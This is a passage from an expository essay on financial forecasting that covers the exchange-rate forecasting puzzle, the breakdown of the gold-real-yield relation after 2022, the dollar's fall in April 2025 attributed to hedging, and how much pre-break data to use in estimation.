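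Suppose half of any growth in x carries over to the next quarter, so that a surprise rise of 1% this quarter leads to another 0.5% next quarter, then 0.25%, and so on, for an eventual total of 2%. Traders know this and react immediately.

| Quarters after the surprise | Total change in x | Total change in the exchange rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | 1.82% |
| 1 | 1.50% | 1.91% |
| 2 | 1.75% | 1.95% |
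| 3 | 1.88% | 1.98% |
| Eventually | 2.00% | 2.00% |

After the first quarter, half of the rise in x is still to come, but the exchange rate has already made 91% of its move. Even a forecaster who knows the model perfectly can predict only the remaining 0.18% move, which is tiny compared with the next quarter's surprise. Past growth in x explains 25% of the variance of the next change in x, but only about 0.3% of the variance of the next change in the exchange rate. A forecaster would need about 300 years of quarterly data to expect a t-statistic of 2 for the exchange-rate relation.

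Engel and West proved that the predictable part disappears as b approaches 1, provided that some of the changes in x are permanent. When b is high, the exchange rate depends mostly on what traders expect in the distant future. Temporary influences will have faded by then, so mainly the permanent ones matter, and traders revise their view of those only when there is news. The result can fail if temporary changes in risk premiums also move the exchange rate.

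Dornbusch's model is a harder case for this argument because it famously implies predictable movements. After a permanent increase in the money supply, the currency falls below its new long-run value and then slowly recovers. But when Engel and colleagues put plausible numbers into a version of the model, the predictable recovery accounted for only 1.2% of the variance of quarterly changes, and at most 2.7% at longer horizons.

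### Is the no-change forecast too strict a test?

Engel and colleagues concluded that economists shouldn't reject a model just because it can't beat the no-change forecast. They proposed other tests, such as whether a currency responds to economic news as the model implies. If exchange rates reflect expectations, today's rate should also help to predict later changes in money supplies or prices, and the researchers found some evidence that it does.

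They also objected to the use of actual future values, because the result depends on how the economist writes the equation. Take s = x + 10(i − i*) + u, where i and i* are the two countries' interest rates. The difference between these rates is approximately f − s, where f is the logarithm of the forward rate. Substituting this and solving for s gives

s = x/11 + 10f/11 + u/11.

The model is the same, but its error is now one-eleventh as large. An economist who put actual future values into the second version would report a far better fit.

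Rogoff (2008), in *Comment on "Exchange Rate Models Are Not As Bad As You Think"*, called this a sleight of hand. The forward rate moves almost one for one with the exchange rate, so the rewritten equation mostly explains the exchange rate with itself. He argued that most studies avoid this problem and that it is no reason to give up out-of-sample tests.

His more important reply was that the Engel–West argument may explain why economic variables are of little use in forecasting, but not why the models fit so badly when the forecaster already knows the variables' actual values. In the models he and Meese tested, the interest rate difference should already reflect what traders expect, so the equation does not leave out expectations about the distant future. A poor fit must then come from unstable coefficients, a wrong equation or some other fault.

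That reply has a weakness, which Meese and Rogoff had noted in 1983. Knowing the actual values can mislead a forecaster if they are related to something the model leaves out. Suppose frightened investors sell a currency, and its central bank raises interest rates in response. A model in which higher rates strengthen a currency will forecast that the currency will rise while it is actually falling. This may explain some of the poor fit, but I would be surprised if it explained all of it across so many models, currencies and coefficients.

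Engel and colleagues beat the no-change forecast sixteen quarters ahead by estimating one relation for many countries at once, but they warned that the success might not last. Their statistical test may also have been too lenient. Rossi (2008), in *Comment on "Exchange Rate Models Are Not As Bad As You Think"*, simulated data in which the economic variables had no advantage in forecasting. When she forecast twenty periods ahead and the data were highly persistent, a test that should have given a false positive 5% of the time gave one 20% of the time.

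Rossi also found that some economic variables helped predict later exchange rates once she allowed their effects to vary over time. But these relationships were unstable, so a forecaster would have had trouble using them.

Rogoff suggested that the glass might be "10 percent full", accepting that the models had some success over very short and very long periods. For example, a currency tends to rise within minutes of an announcement that makes traders expect higher interest rates. But over periods of one month to one year, the original result had held up for 25 years.

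### When traders change what they watch

In a 2004 paper, Philippe Bacchetta and Eric van Wincoop proposed the scapegoat model to explain why the relations between economic variables and exchange rates might be unstable. Traders can't see everything that moves a currency. If a large investor quietly buys dollars and the dollar rises, they look for a visible cause, and may settle on American interest rates because those are unusually high. Interest rates become the scapegoat, and traders react more strongly to news about them. Later, the trade deficit may take their place. Engel and Wu (2024) explain in *Exchange Rate Models are Better than You Think* that, under this model, the variables that drive the exchange rate change over time.

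Such changes could make a model less accurate than the no-change forecast even if economic variables always matter. Suppose two unrelated variables, x₁ and x₂, each have a variance of 1. The monthly change in the exchange rate is 2x₁ + e while traders watch the first variable, and 2x₂ + e after they switch to the second. If e has a variance of 4, the variable traders are watching explains half of the variance in the monthly changes in either period.

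A forecaster who fits the model to the first period and uses it in the second has an average squared error of 4 + 4 + 4 = 12, even with perfect knowledge of both variables. The no-change forecast's average squared error is 8. If the forecaster instead fits the model to equal amounts of data from both periods, each variable gets a coefficient of 1 and the average squared error is 6. This is only half of the possible improvement over the no-change forecast.

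This would explain why the models of the 1970s fitted well in sample but then forecast poorly, even when given the actual future values of their economic variables. An ordinary structural break would also explain it. To tell the two explanations apart, economists would need to know which variables traders were watching at each date, and they can't learn that from exchange rates alone.

### A better fit since 1999

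Engel and Wu fitted an extended model to monthly changes in the dollar from January 1999 to August 2023. The model includes real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation) and inflation in both countries, the American trade balance, and the exchange rate's earlier level, adjusted for prices. They also added global risk and demand for liquidity, which the models of the 1970s lacked. They measured global risk by how much more companies pay to borrow than the American government does, and demand for liquidity by the interest that investors give up to hold US government bonds because these are easy to sell in a crisis.

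The model explained 24% of the monthly changes in the pound and 38% of those in the Australian dollar. The figures for the euro and four other currencies fell within this range. When the American real interest rate rose by one percentage point, the US dollar gained 1.12% against the Australian dollar, and an equal rise in the Australian rate had the opposite effect. The US dollar also rose when global risk increased. Engel and Wu treated the yen and the Swiss franc separately, partly because investors also buy these two currencies for safety.

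They then fitted the model to successive twenty-year periods starting in 1973, leaving out liquidity because the data didn't go back far enough. In the early periods the model explained little, and some coefficients had the wrong sign. The fit then improved almost continuously. They also ran a test like Meese and Rogoff's, using actual values of the economic variables. The model showed no significant explanatory power in the early years but did later. Their test allows for noise in the estimated coefficients, so passing it is easier than having smaller errors than the no-change forecast. Rogoff had noticed cases in the 2008 study where a model passed this test even though its errors were larger.

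Engel and Wu attribute the improvement to monetary policy. If people come to expect one percentage point more inflation and the central bank raises its interest rate by only 0.8 points, the real rate falls by 0.2 points, which encourages spending and can produce the inflation people expected. Exchange rates can then move because of beliefs that have little to do with economic conditions. If the central bank instead raises its rate by 1.5 points, the real rate rises and such beliefs don't sustain themselves. Engel and Wu estimated that central banks moved from the first kind of policy to the second, the United States earlier than most, and that the improvement in fit followed these changes closely.

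Evidence from inflation announcements supports the same conclusion. If traders trust a central bank to fight inflation, news of unexpectedly high inflation should strengthen the currency, because they will expect the bank to raise interest rates. Outside the United States, this reaction was stronger in the later part of the data, though the necessary surveys of traders began only in 1997.

The explanation is plausible, but other things changed in the same decades. Rogoff mentions that Japan's money markets were still highly regulated in the 1970s, and that the United States limited the interest banks could pay. Twenty-year periods also make the timing less clear, since one that ends in 1999 includes data from 1979.

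Hindsight may also have improved the fit. Economists began to emphasise global risk and liquidity after noticing that the dollar moved with them in the same years. However, interest rates and inflation, which economists had already proposed in the 1970s, contributed about as much to the fit as the other variables. The dollar's relation with risk may not last either, since the dollar fell during a market panic in April 2025.

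### Explaining a month and forecasting it

The model's R² of 24% to 38% measures how well it explains a month's exchange rate movement from what happened in the same month. Four of its eight variables are the changes during the month in the two real interest rates, global risk and the demand for liquidity. Only the previous month's price-adjusted exchange rate is certain to be available before the month starts. When a financial crisis breaks out and the dollar jumps, the model can attribute much of the jump to risk, but a forecaster would have had to predict the crisis.

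Engel and Wu (2023), in *Forecasting the U.S. Dollar in the 21st Century*, used data from January 1999 to March 2020 to test whether twelve measures of global risk and financial conditions, such as expected stock market volatility, could forecast the average dollar exchange rate. The forecasts used only information available in advance. None of the measures had any forecasting power one month ahead when used alone.

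Some of the measures seemed to help forecast exchange rates one, three and five years ahead, but a forecast based only on the current exchange rate did better than any of them. It predicted that an unusually strong dollar would weaken and an unusually weak one would strengthen, and had an in-sample R² of 76% five years ahead.

Even this predictability may not have been real, since the data contain only about four separate five-year periods. As with the dividend-price ratio, comparing a series with an average that nobody knew at the time can also make it look predictable. When Engel and Wu simulated random walks of this length, apparent predictability was common enough that they couldn't reject a random walk for the real exchange rates at the usual significance levels. They came close in many cases, so with a longer record, the dollar may yet prove somewhat predictable over several years.

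## What changed for gold after 2022 and for the dollar in 2025?

Many investors use rules much simpler than Engel and Wu's model. They expect gold to fall when real yields rise, and the dollar to rise when American interest rates do. Both rules had worked for years, and both make economic sense. But in 2022 real yields jumped and gold ended the year almost unchanged, and in April 2025 American yields jumped and the dollar fell. Analysts have since blamed the first failure on gold purchases by central banks, and the second on foreign investors who rushed to protect themselves against a weaker dollar. The rules included neither variable, and nobody could measure either well at the time.

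### Why gold should fall when real yields rise

Gold pays no interest, so its owner gives up whatever a safe bond would have paid. PIMCO, an American investment firm, explains how this affects gold's price using an imaginary asset that cannot default and keeps its purchasing power in the long run. Investors will pay close to full value for such an asset when safe bonds pay little after inflation, but will want a discount when bonds pay more.

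Suppose investors expect an ounce of gold to be worth $2,000, in today's money, 22 years from now. If they can earn a real yield of y on bonds, they will pay

P = 2,000 / (1 + y)²².

At a real yield of 1% the ounce is worth $1,607, and at 2% it is worth $1,294, or about 20% less. Theory supports the direction of this effect but not its size, because gold has no maturity date and nothing makes 22 years the right number. PIMCO estimated it from data for 2006 to 2022, with a regression that amounts to

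ln(real gold price) = a − 0.222 × real yield,

where the real yield, in per cent, is that of ten-year US government bonds protected against inflation. PIMCO warned that there was "nothing magic" about the estimate and that it might change.

The regression uses levels, which can make unrelated series look related. PIMCO defends this by arguing that the two series are cointegrated, meaning that each may wander but the gap between the gold price and the level implied by yields keeps closing. The sample also starts just after a break. The first American exchange-traded fund (ETF) for gold opened in late 2004 and brought in many new buyers, and in 2005 gold rose far more than yields could explain.

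Even when the regression fitted well, it was better at explaining gold prices than at forecasting them. In April 2013, gold fell by 15% on talk that the Federal Reserve would buy fewer bonds. Real yields jumped two weeks later and rose by 0.57 percentage points over May, which the formula equates to a fall of about 12% in the gold price. PIMCO interpreted the drop in gold as an early warning about interest rates. Anyone using interest rates to forecast gold would have seen the signal only after gold had fallen.

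### The regression and the gold price

The table compares the regression with what happened in four periods. The 2013 and 2022 figures come from the World Gold Council, an association of gold-mining companies. The 2026 figures come from analysts at the investment bank Jefferies, quoted in Kitco's *Gold can recover despite higher real yields as rate pressures ease* (2026), and at the precious-metals company Heraeus, quoted in Hoffman's *Gold price follows the dollar in the short-term* (2026).

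| Period | Rise in the real yield, in points | Change in gold implied by the regression | Actual change in gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1.5 | −28% | almost −30% |
| 2022 | 2.5 | −43% | +0.4% |
| Late January to early August 2026 | 0.5 | −11% | about −25% |
| Late January to mid-November 2026 | 0.9 | −19% | −33.5% |

The implied changes are adjusted for inflation, but the actual ones are not. This matters most for 2022, when American consumer prices rose by about 7%, so gold lost about 6% of its purchasing power. The regression implied a price of about $1,110 at the end of that year, and the actual price was $1,814.

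For much of 2022, users of the regression had little reason to doubt it. Gold jumped in February and March, when Russia invaded Ukraine, but then fell for months as real yields climbed, and PIMCO concluded that yields were again the main influence. The price recovered late in the year. PIMCO's sample included at least part of 2022, so the regression's failure wasn't purely out-of-sample, but one bad year has little effect on a regression fitted to sixteen years of data.

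At the end of 2022, gold was about 60% more expensive than the regression implied. Anyone who believed in cointegration would have expected the gap to close, just as the investor in the earlier example expected shares to return to 15 times earnings. Instead gold tripled, to a record of $5,600 in late January 2026. Even after allowing for about 10% inflation, the real yield would have had to fall by more than four and a half percentage points to explain that rise. It ended at 1.89%, so it would have had to start at about 6.5%, but even the ordinary ten-year yield, before subtracting inflation, was only 3.7% in January 2023.

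### Central banks as buyers

Brüggen, Habib and colleagues (2025) at the European Central Bank (ECB) report in *Gold demand* that gold prices and real yields were negatively correlated between 2008 and early 2022, but that the correlation broke down after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They take this to suggest that other influences, such as geopolitical risk, have affected the price. Central banks accounted for more than 20% of world gold demand in 2024, up from an average of about 10% in the 2010s. They bought more than 1,000 tonnes a year from 2022 to 2024 and about 850 tonnes in 2025, according to the ECB's *The international role of the euro, June 2026* (2026).

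Reasonable evidence suggests that central banks bought gold partly because they worried about sanctions. In a survey from early 2024, a quarter of the central banks in emerging and developing economies mentioned either sanctions or changes they expected in the international monetary system. Brüggen and colleagues also cite research on the ten largest annual increases since 1999 in gold's share of a country's reserves. In five of these cases, the country faced sanctions that year or the year before. A central bank that worries about sanctions won't sell its gold just because the yield on American bonds rises by a percentage point.

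There is less evidence about how much these purchases raised the price. Brüggen and colleagues note that, by some accounts, the supply of gold has responded readily to higher demand in past decades, which would limit their effect on the price. In 2025, central banks bought less gold than the year before, yet its price rose by about 60%. Private investors bought nearly 2,200 tonnes, almost twice as much as in 2024, so their buying is the more obvious explanation for the rise.

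The amount of gold central banks buy is also hard to interpret because it depends on the price. The ECB thinks high prices probably discouraged some central banks from buying in 2025. When gold weakened in the third quarter of 2026, central banks bought 321 tonnes, the most in any quarter since late 2024. A World Gold Council strategist quoted in 财联社's *全球央行，扫货黄金* (2026) said the lower price may have encouraged them. A regression of the gold price on these purchases could therefore make it look as if central bank buying lowers the price.

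### A higher base or a lost sensitivity?

The failure of 2022 could mean that a, the constant in the regression, had risen while the effect of yields stayed the same. Maymin and Maymin (2026), who manage money at the investment firm Janus Henderson, take this view in *Chart to Watch*, arguing that central banks have lifted gold to a permanently higher base from which it still falls when real yields rise. Alternatively, the coefficient of 0.222 may have shrunk, perhaps to almost nothing. An analyst at the bank UBS leaned toward this explanation in November 2026, writing of gold's "reduced sensitivity" to the latest rise in real yields (quoted in Hoffman, 2026, *Gold adds resilience despite near-term headwinds, copper will hit $15,500/t in 2027*).

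The 2022 data alone can't show whether the base rose by enough to cancel a 43% fall or yields no longer affected the gold price. Another large move in yields, in 2026, helps separate the two readings. When the real yield rose from 1.89% to 2.83%, the old coefficient implied a 19% fall in gold and a coefficient of zero implied no fall, but gold fell by a third. Heraeus's analysts concluded that the old inverse relation had returned, and on these figures it is hard to see how the sensitivity could have vanished.

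But this was one episode, and it began at a record high, which makes any later fall look large. The dollar also rose by about 7% against other major currencies. Heraeus estimates that a 1% rise in the dollar in 2026 typically coincided with a fall of a little more than 2% in gold, so the dollar's rise would correspond to a further fall of about 14%. Adding this to the 19% would almost exactly account for the whole fall, but would count some of the same news twice, because higher yields tend to strengthen the dollar.

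Some of the selling seems to have had little to do with yields. Gold lost almost 7% within a few days in November, although real yields were still below their early-October level, an analyst told Christensen (2026) in *Gold's $4,000 support breaks as Fed fears grow; analysts eye $3,800*. A week later, gold fell by more than $100 on a day when yields eased. Wagner (2026), in *Gold futures sink below $3,700 as 5% yields pull money out*, attributed this fall to momentum and forced sales.

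Monthly changes since 2022 would provide a better test, because a constant drops out of a regression on changes. Suppose the part of gold's monthly return that yields don't explain has a standard deviation of 5%, and the real yield typically changes by 0.2 points a month. After four years, the standard error of the estimated effect would be about 3.6% per point, small enough to distinguish an effect of 22% from one of 11% or zero. The earlier examples with stock returns needed centuries of data because they involved forecasting, whereas here the yield only has to explain gold's return in the same month. The analyst would still have to include the dollar and check that the result doesn't depend entirely on a few weeks in 2026.

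A short-run relation can last for decades without explaining long-run changes in price. Heraeus's analysts found a correlation of −0.31 between daily changes in gold and in the dollar since 1990, yet both rose over that period, gold almost tenfold and the dollar index by about 10%. The World Gold Council likewise described real yields as a reliable influence on gold over days, weeks and months, but a weaker one over quarters and years.

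A single step up in the base doesn't fit the data either. If the old coefficient still held in 2025, real yields would have had to fall by about two points, from nearly 4% to 1.94%, to explain that year's rise in gold, but they had not been near 4% since at least 2008. So the base must have kept rising in 2025, when central banks were buying less. By the same arithmetic, it fell by almost a fifth between January and November 2026, even though central banks had bought 675 tonnes by the end of September, 6% more than in the same months of 2025, according to Holmes (2026), in *Gold SWOT*. At about $3,730, gold was still worth twice as much as at the end of 2022, with real yields close to their highest since 2008, so something did raise the base. But central bank purchases match its rises and falls poorly.

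### The dollar in April 2025

On 2 April 2025, the American government announced much higher tariffs than investors had expected, and share prices fell sharply. *What safe haven after the April US tariff announcement?* (Baudino, Grothe and colleagues, 2025) reports that the ten-year Treasury yield rose by almost half a percentage point between 4 and 11 April, the third-largest weekly rise since 1986, while German yields fell. By the simple rule, the dollar should have gained. Engel and Wu's model would also have predicted a gain, because in that model higher American interest rates and greater global risk both raise the dollar. Textbook theory also holds that a country's tariffs tend to strengthen its currency.

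Instead, the dollar fell by 3.5% against six major currencies in two weeks, according to *Are foreign investors more cautious over the US dollar?*, an analysis for the Banque de France by Le and El Dahaby (2026). By mid-November 2025 the dollar had lost 12% against the euro since the start of the year, with more than half of that loss coming after 1 April.

This hurt foreign investors. Since 2008, the dollar had usually risen when American shares fell, and many investors had relied on that pattern and left their holdings unprotected against a fall in the dollar. Suppose a European owns American shares worth €100 and they lose 10% in dollar terms. The shares are then worth €94.50 if the dollar gains 5% against the euro, but only €85.50 if it loses 5%.

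### How hedging can push the dollar down

Shin, Wooldridge and Xia (2025) argue in *US dollar's slide in April 2025* that investors who then hurried to protect themselves contributed significantly to the dollar's fall. All three work at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks.

Suppose a Japanese insurer owns $100 million of American bonds and has hedged 40% of them against a fall in the dollar. It decides to raise that to 60%, so it agrees to sell a bank another $20 million for yen in three months, at an exchange rate fixed now. The bank doesn't want to be exposed to the dollar, so it borrows $20 million and sells it for yen today. That sale puts immediate downward pressure on the dollar, even though the insurer hasn't sold any bonds.

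*Global FX markets when hedging takes centre stage* (Huang, Krohn and Sushko, 2025) explains why so many investors had to do this at the same time. The cost of a hedge depends mainly on the gap between American and local short-term interest rates. During 2022, the annual cost of hedging dollars rose from 0.7% to 3.5% for investors in the euro area and from 0.3% to 5.5% for those in Japan. Japanese life insurers cut the proportion they hedged from roughly 60% to 40%, and Australian pension funds cut the hedged proportion of their stocks from nearly 30% to 20%.

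Part of the evidence that hedging contributed to the dollar's weakness is that, as Shin and colleagues found, its largest falls in April came while Asian markets were open. Lambert (2025) explains in *Hedgers Contributed to Dollar Weakness*, an account of their paper, that US Treasury bonds rose in price during those hours. If Asian investors had been dumping Treasuries and taking the money home, both the dollar and Treasuries should have fallen. Hedging also became more expensive relative to the interest-rate gap, as one would expect if many investors wanted it at once.

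The trading-hours evidence is weaker than it first looks because it doesn't by itself identify who was selling or why. FXStreet's *Time of day patterns in forex are surprisingly persistent* (2025), published on 25 April, reported unusually strong time-of-day patterns that month and attributed them to Asian central banks fleeing American assets. But it also noted that the dollar had been falling against the yen during Japanese hours for more than 15 years, so the April pattern was an unusually strong version of an old one. The simultaneous rise in Treasury prices favours hedging as the explanation, but it rules out only sales of Treasuries in those hours. Investors could still have been selling shares or betting against the dollar.

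Later data showed that a lot of hedging did take place. Huang and colleagues estimate that the tariff news added about $1.5 trillion a day to currency trading in April, including roughly $400 billion in forward contracts, the kind the insurer used. In *Investment funds' de facto currency risk exposure*, Lindoso, Schrimpf and colleagues (2026) estimate that euro area equity funds went from hedging about half of their dollar exposure to hedging almost all of it. Bond funds were already almost fully hedged.

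But Lindoso and colleagues inferred these shares from how each fund's returns moved with the dollar, using a year of data for each estimate. Baudino and colleagues used the size of the funds' currency contracts and found that equity funds' contracts came to less than 10% of their dollar securities. The samples and methods differ, but estimates as far apart as 10% and 50% leave the true amount of hedging very uncertain.

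### Rival explanations

In *FX Hedging Could Weaken Dollar, Scale Unclear*, Amy Wang Huber, an economist who studies currency hedging, told Yung that the BIS account was plausible but unproven. The dollar index fell by 2% on 3 April alone, and Huber asked how much extra hedging it would have taken to cause that fall in one day, with nobody willing to buy the dollars. A currency can also fall with hardly any trading if everyone decides at once that it is worth less.

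Brookings' *Worrying signs for the US dollar* (2025) proposes that investors had begun to worry about American government debt. It compares the episode to Britain in late 2022, when yields rose and the pound fell together. It also attributes much of the dollar's earlier decline to Germany's plan to borrow and spend more, which lowered the dollar by 4% in March. Baudino and colleagues cite another possible cause, a loss of confidence in American institutions, including the independence of the Federal Reserve.

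Capital flows suggest that foreign investors didn't leave America for long. They sold American shares and Treasuries in April but were buying heavily again in May. Le and El Dahaby report that by the end of July, foreigners' net purchases for the year were well above average. This fits hedging better than flight, since investors who hedge against a falling dollar keep their American assets. But hedging doesn't explain the first day of the dollar's fall. Lambert notes that a loss of confidence may have started the fall, with hedging only following. Huang and colleagues also say that low hedging beforehand amplified the shock. I find it most convincing that the tariffs and lower expectations triggered the fall and hedging kept it going for weeks.

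### Has the usual relation returned?

Baudino and colleagues found that the correlation between yields and the dollar turned positive again after mid-June 2025 but was still weaker in November than in 2024. Le and El Dahaby date the full return of the dollar's protective role to late August. That role weakened again in early 2026, when the US government threatened Europe with tariffs over Greenland. The ECB describes a similar reaction to the news that the Justice Department had subpoenaed the Federal Reserve.

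Later in 2026 the results were still mixed. In September, the ten-year yield reached a three-year high near 4.85% while the dollar stayed weak, according to the trading site ActionForex's *US 10-Year Yield Breaks Three-Year High* (2026). In November, the yield passed 5% and the dollar rose to its highest level since April 2025. The Irish Times' *The mighty dollar is back* (2026) attributes the turnaround to the artificial intelligence boom and a reversal in expectations about American interest rates. So the old rule has worked again lately, with interruptions that mostly came when the bad news was about American policy. There are too few of these interruptions to establish a new rule.

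### What forecasters could have known at the time

Gold prices, exchange rates and yields are available every second, but the variables that analysts later used to explain the failures are not. The World Gold Council publishes estimates of central banks' purchases about a month after each quarter, and central banks had not disclosed almost two-thirds of the purchases in its latest estimate. A consultancy estimates the undisclosed purchases from trade statistics and fieldwork. In early 2023, the Council wrote that unreported purchases made it difficult to tell when central banks had bought. Totals for past years can also change. Articles from November 2026 give two different totals for 2025, 863 and 848 tonnes.

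For the dollar, the evidence on hedging took a year to arrive.

| Published | Evidence |
|---|---|
| April 2025, daily | Exchange rates, yields and the market price of hedging |
| June 2025 | Dutch pension funds' hedging; the BIS analysis of trading hours |
| July 2025 | Danish insurers' and pension funds' hedging |
| September 2025 | Currency trading in April; Australian pension funds' hedging |
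| October 2025 | Japanese life insurers' hedging |
| April 2026 | Estimates for euro area investment funds |

On 20 May, seven weeks after the tariff announcement, Shin said it was too soon to know whether investors were selling American assets or only hedging, as China Daily (2025) reported. The BIS paper that emphasised hedging came out a month later. The April trading figures exist only because the BIS's survey of the currency market, held every three years, happened to fall in that month.

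Neither variable was a complete surprise. PIMCO had listed central banks' purchases among the other influences on gold, along with new investment products, the dollar, investors' appetite for risk and Indian import rules, but did not estimate how much a given purchase would move the price. By Maymin and Maymin's figures, central banks had bought about 500 tonnes a year for a decade before 2022, so the data offered little basis for estimating the effect of a doubling. As with any omitted variable, leaving out these purchases led to forecast errors when their average level shifted. To anticipate those errors, a forecaster in 2021 would have had to pick central banks' purchases from PIMCO's list.

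In hindsight, almost any variable that changed at the right time will fit the data. A variable that equals 0 before the invasion of Ukraine and 1 afterwards would explain gold's higher level about as well as central banks' purchases do, so a good explanation has to account for other facts too. Central banks' purchases explain 2025 and 2026 poorly, because they and gold's base moved in opposite directions in those years. Hedging is a somewhat better explanation for the dollar, because it also accounts for foreigners' continued buying of American assets and the higher price of hedges. But it could not have shown in advance when the dollar would move. Someone who knew in March 2025 that foreign investors had hedged little of their dollar holdings would have known that the dollar was vulnerable, but the same had been true throughout 2024, when the dollar was strong.

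## How much old data should a forecaster use after a break?

By early 2024, anyone who forecast gold from real yields knew that the old relation had failed about two years earlier. They could refit the regression to those two years alone and get a very uncertain estimate, or include the sixteen years before 2022 as well and get a precise estimate of something partly out of date. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) show in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* that forecasts are often more accurate if some of the old data stay in, although the standard advice is to discard everything from before the break.

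### The cost of old data and the cost of dropping them

Take the simplest forecast of a stock return, the average of past returns. Suppose the true mean was constant for n₁ months, then fell by d, and has been constant again for n₂ months. Let n be the total number of months and σ² the variance of monthly returns. An average over all n months is too high by d × n₁/n, because that share of the data has the old mean. Random variation in the returns adds a variance of σ²/n. The average squared error of the estimate is therefore

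(d × n₁/n)² + σ²/n with all the data, and

σ²/n₂ with only the months after the break.

Pesaran and Pick (2010), in *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows*, use the same formula for a random walk whose drift changes.

Suppose there are 600 months of returns with a standard deviation of 4.5%, and the mean fell by 0.5 percentage points five years ago. The average of all 600 months is 0.45 points too high, which adds 0.20 to its average squared error, and random variation adds 0.03. The average of the last 60 months is unbiased, but random variation gives it an average squared error of 4.5²/60, or 0.34. So even a forecaster who knows the exact date of the break does better by using all 600 months. If the break was ten years ago, the post-break average is slightly better, with an average squared error of 0.17 compared with 0.19 for the full average.

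Setting the two formulas equal shows that ignoring the break is better as long as

d² < σ²(1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

The right-hand side is the variance of the estimated difference between the old and new means. The forecaster should therefore start dropping old data when the break's expected t-statistic reaches 1, which takes about eight years in this example. With 540 months of data before the break, the expected t-statistic would reach 2 only after 67 years, so the break matters for the forecast long before a test is likely to detect it.

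All these errors are small compared with the variance of next month's return, which is 20.25. Five years after the break, dropping the old data raises the total squared error by about 0.5%, but that is as large as the out-of-sample R² that Campbell and Thompson found useful.

The forecaster can also keep only some of the old months. In the best single window, old months make up a share σ²/(2n₂d²) of the data. If reaching that share would take more old months than exist, the best window includes all of them. Five years after the break, this means adding 125 old months to the 60 new ones, and ten years after it, adding 61 to 120. Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2013), in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, show that keeping every month and giving the old ones less weight is better still. The best weight for a new month is 1 + n₁d²/σ² times that for an old month, or 7.7 times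 in the five-year case.

| Data used | Error five years after the break | Error ten years after the break |
|---|---|---|
| All 600 months, weighted equally | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Only months after the break | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Best single window | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Best weights for old and new months | 0.16 | 0.11 |

The formulas in the last two rows require the size of the break as well as its date. Anyone who knew that the mean had fallen by 0.5 points could subtract 0.5 from each old return and use all 600 months, for an error of 0.03. So the formulas are more useful as a guide to when old data help. Pesaran and Timmermann conclude that a forecaster should keep more old data if the break is small or recent, or if the series has become noisier since the break. In the last case, the old data come from a calmer period, so random variation affects each month less.

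The same trade-off exists in other models. For autoregressive models, Pesaran and Timmermann found that the best window also depends on whether the break made the series more or less persistent. Nocciola shows in *Finite sample forecast properties and window length under breaks in cointegrated systems* that older data can also help forecast cointegrated series. PIMCO believed that gold and real yields were cointegrated.

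### Choosing a window when the break is uncertain

Pesaran and Timmermann compared several ways to choose the data when neither the date nor the size of the break is known. The simplest is to estimate the date with Bai and Perron's procedure and use only the data after it. Their trade-off method also estimates the size and puts both into a formula for the best window. Cross-validation sets aside the last quarter of the data, tries many starting dates for the window, and picks the one that would have best forecast the data set aside. Pooling averages the forecasts from every possible window, so it doesn't require estimating a break.

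They tested these methods on 5,000 simulated series of 100 observations, in which the outcome depended on its own past and on one other variable. After observation 75, the effect of that variable rose from 1 to 1.5 (a small break) or to 2 (a large one). In another version, the coefficients stayed the same but the standard deviation of the shocks quadrupled. The table gives each method's average squared error divided by that of a forecast using all the data, so a figure below 1 is an improvement.

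| Method | No change | Small break | Large break | Only the shocks change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data after the estimated break | 1.02 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 1.21 |
| Trade-off formula | 1.02 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 1.19 |
| Cross-validation, no estimated date | 1.03 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 1.03 |
| Pooling, no estimated date | 1.03 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 1.04 |

Dropping the old data works best after a large break, whose date is easy to estimate, while pooling old and new data is better after a small one. In both cases, the trade-off formula did slightly worse than dropping the old data, which it is meant to improve on, because the size of a break is hard to estimate from 25 new observations. Looking for a break was most harmful when only the shocks had changed, raising the average squared error by about a fifth.

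Even the "small" break is large for financial markets. The simulated series were highly predictable, so a change in a coefficient had a visible effect that would be mostly hidden in monthly returns.

### Averaging across windows and down-weighting old data

Pooling also works well for the average return in the earlier example. The forecaster can average the returns over the last 30 months, the last 31 months and so on up to all 600, and then average the results. A return from forty years ago has little influence on the final figure because it is only in the longest windows, while last month's return is in every one.

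Exponential down-weighting does this more directly. Each month gets a fixed percentage less weight than the month after it, and the forecaster has to choose the percentage. A rolling window gives equal weight to the latest months, such as the last 120, and none to earlier months. The table shows the errors of these methods in the example, including the case where the mean never changed.

| Method | No break | Five years after the break | Ten years after the break |
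|---|---|---|---|
| All 600 months | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Latest 120 months | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Average across windows | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Weights falling by 1% a month | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Weights falling by 5% a month | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Averaging across windows does better here than the best single window, although it uses no information about the break. If there was no break, it adds 0.03 to the squared error, a little over 0.1% of the total. Reducing the weight on older data by 1% a month does about as well after a break but adds more error when there wasn't one. At 5% a month, the forecast depends almost entirely on the last few years, and random variation makes it worse than a plain average in every column.

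Pesaran and colleagues got almost the same weights as averaging does by assuming that a break was equally likely at any date and working out the best weights on average. In a long sample, the weight for month t out of T is roughly proportional to −ln(1 − t/T). With 600 months, a return from five years ago counts about 3.3 times as much as one from 25 years ago. If there was no break, these weights double the variance of the estimated mean, from 0.03 to 0.07 in the example.

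Data from an earlier regime should sometimes get more weight than data from the current one. Pesaran and colleagues show that this can happen when a series has had two breaks, because errors from the two old regimes can partly cancel out. But a forecaster would need to know a lot about both breaks to take advantage of this.

### Intercept corrections and differencing

A forecaster can also leave the model as it is and adjust its forecasts. An intercept correction adds the model's latest error to its next forecast. Meese and Rogoff similarly carried part of each exchange-rate error forward.

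In the earlier example where a constant dropped from 10 to 3.3, the old model's forecasts were 6.7 too high in every period. If the shocks have a variance of 1, its average squared error is about 45. With an intercept correction, the first forecast after the drop is still wrong, but later forecasts are unbiased and their average squared error is 2. The correction adds 1 to the average squared error because it carries the latest shock into the next forecast. It adds the same amount when nothing has changed, which doubles the average squared error from 1 to 2.

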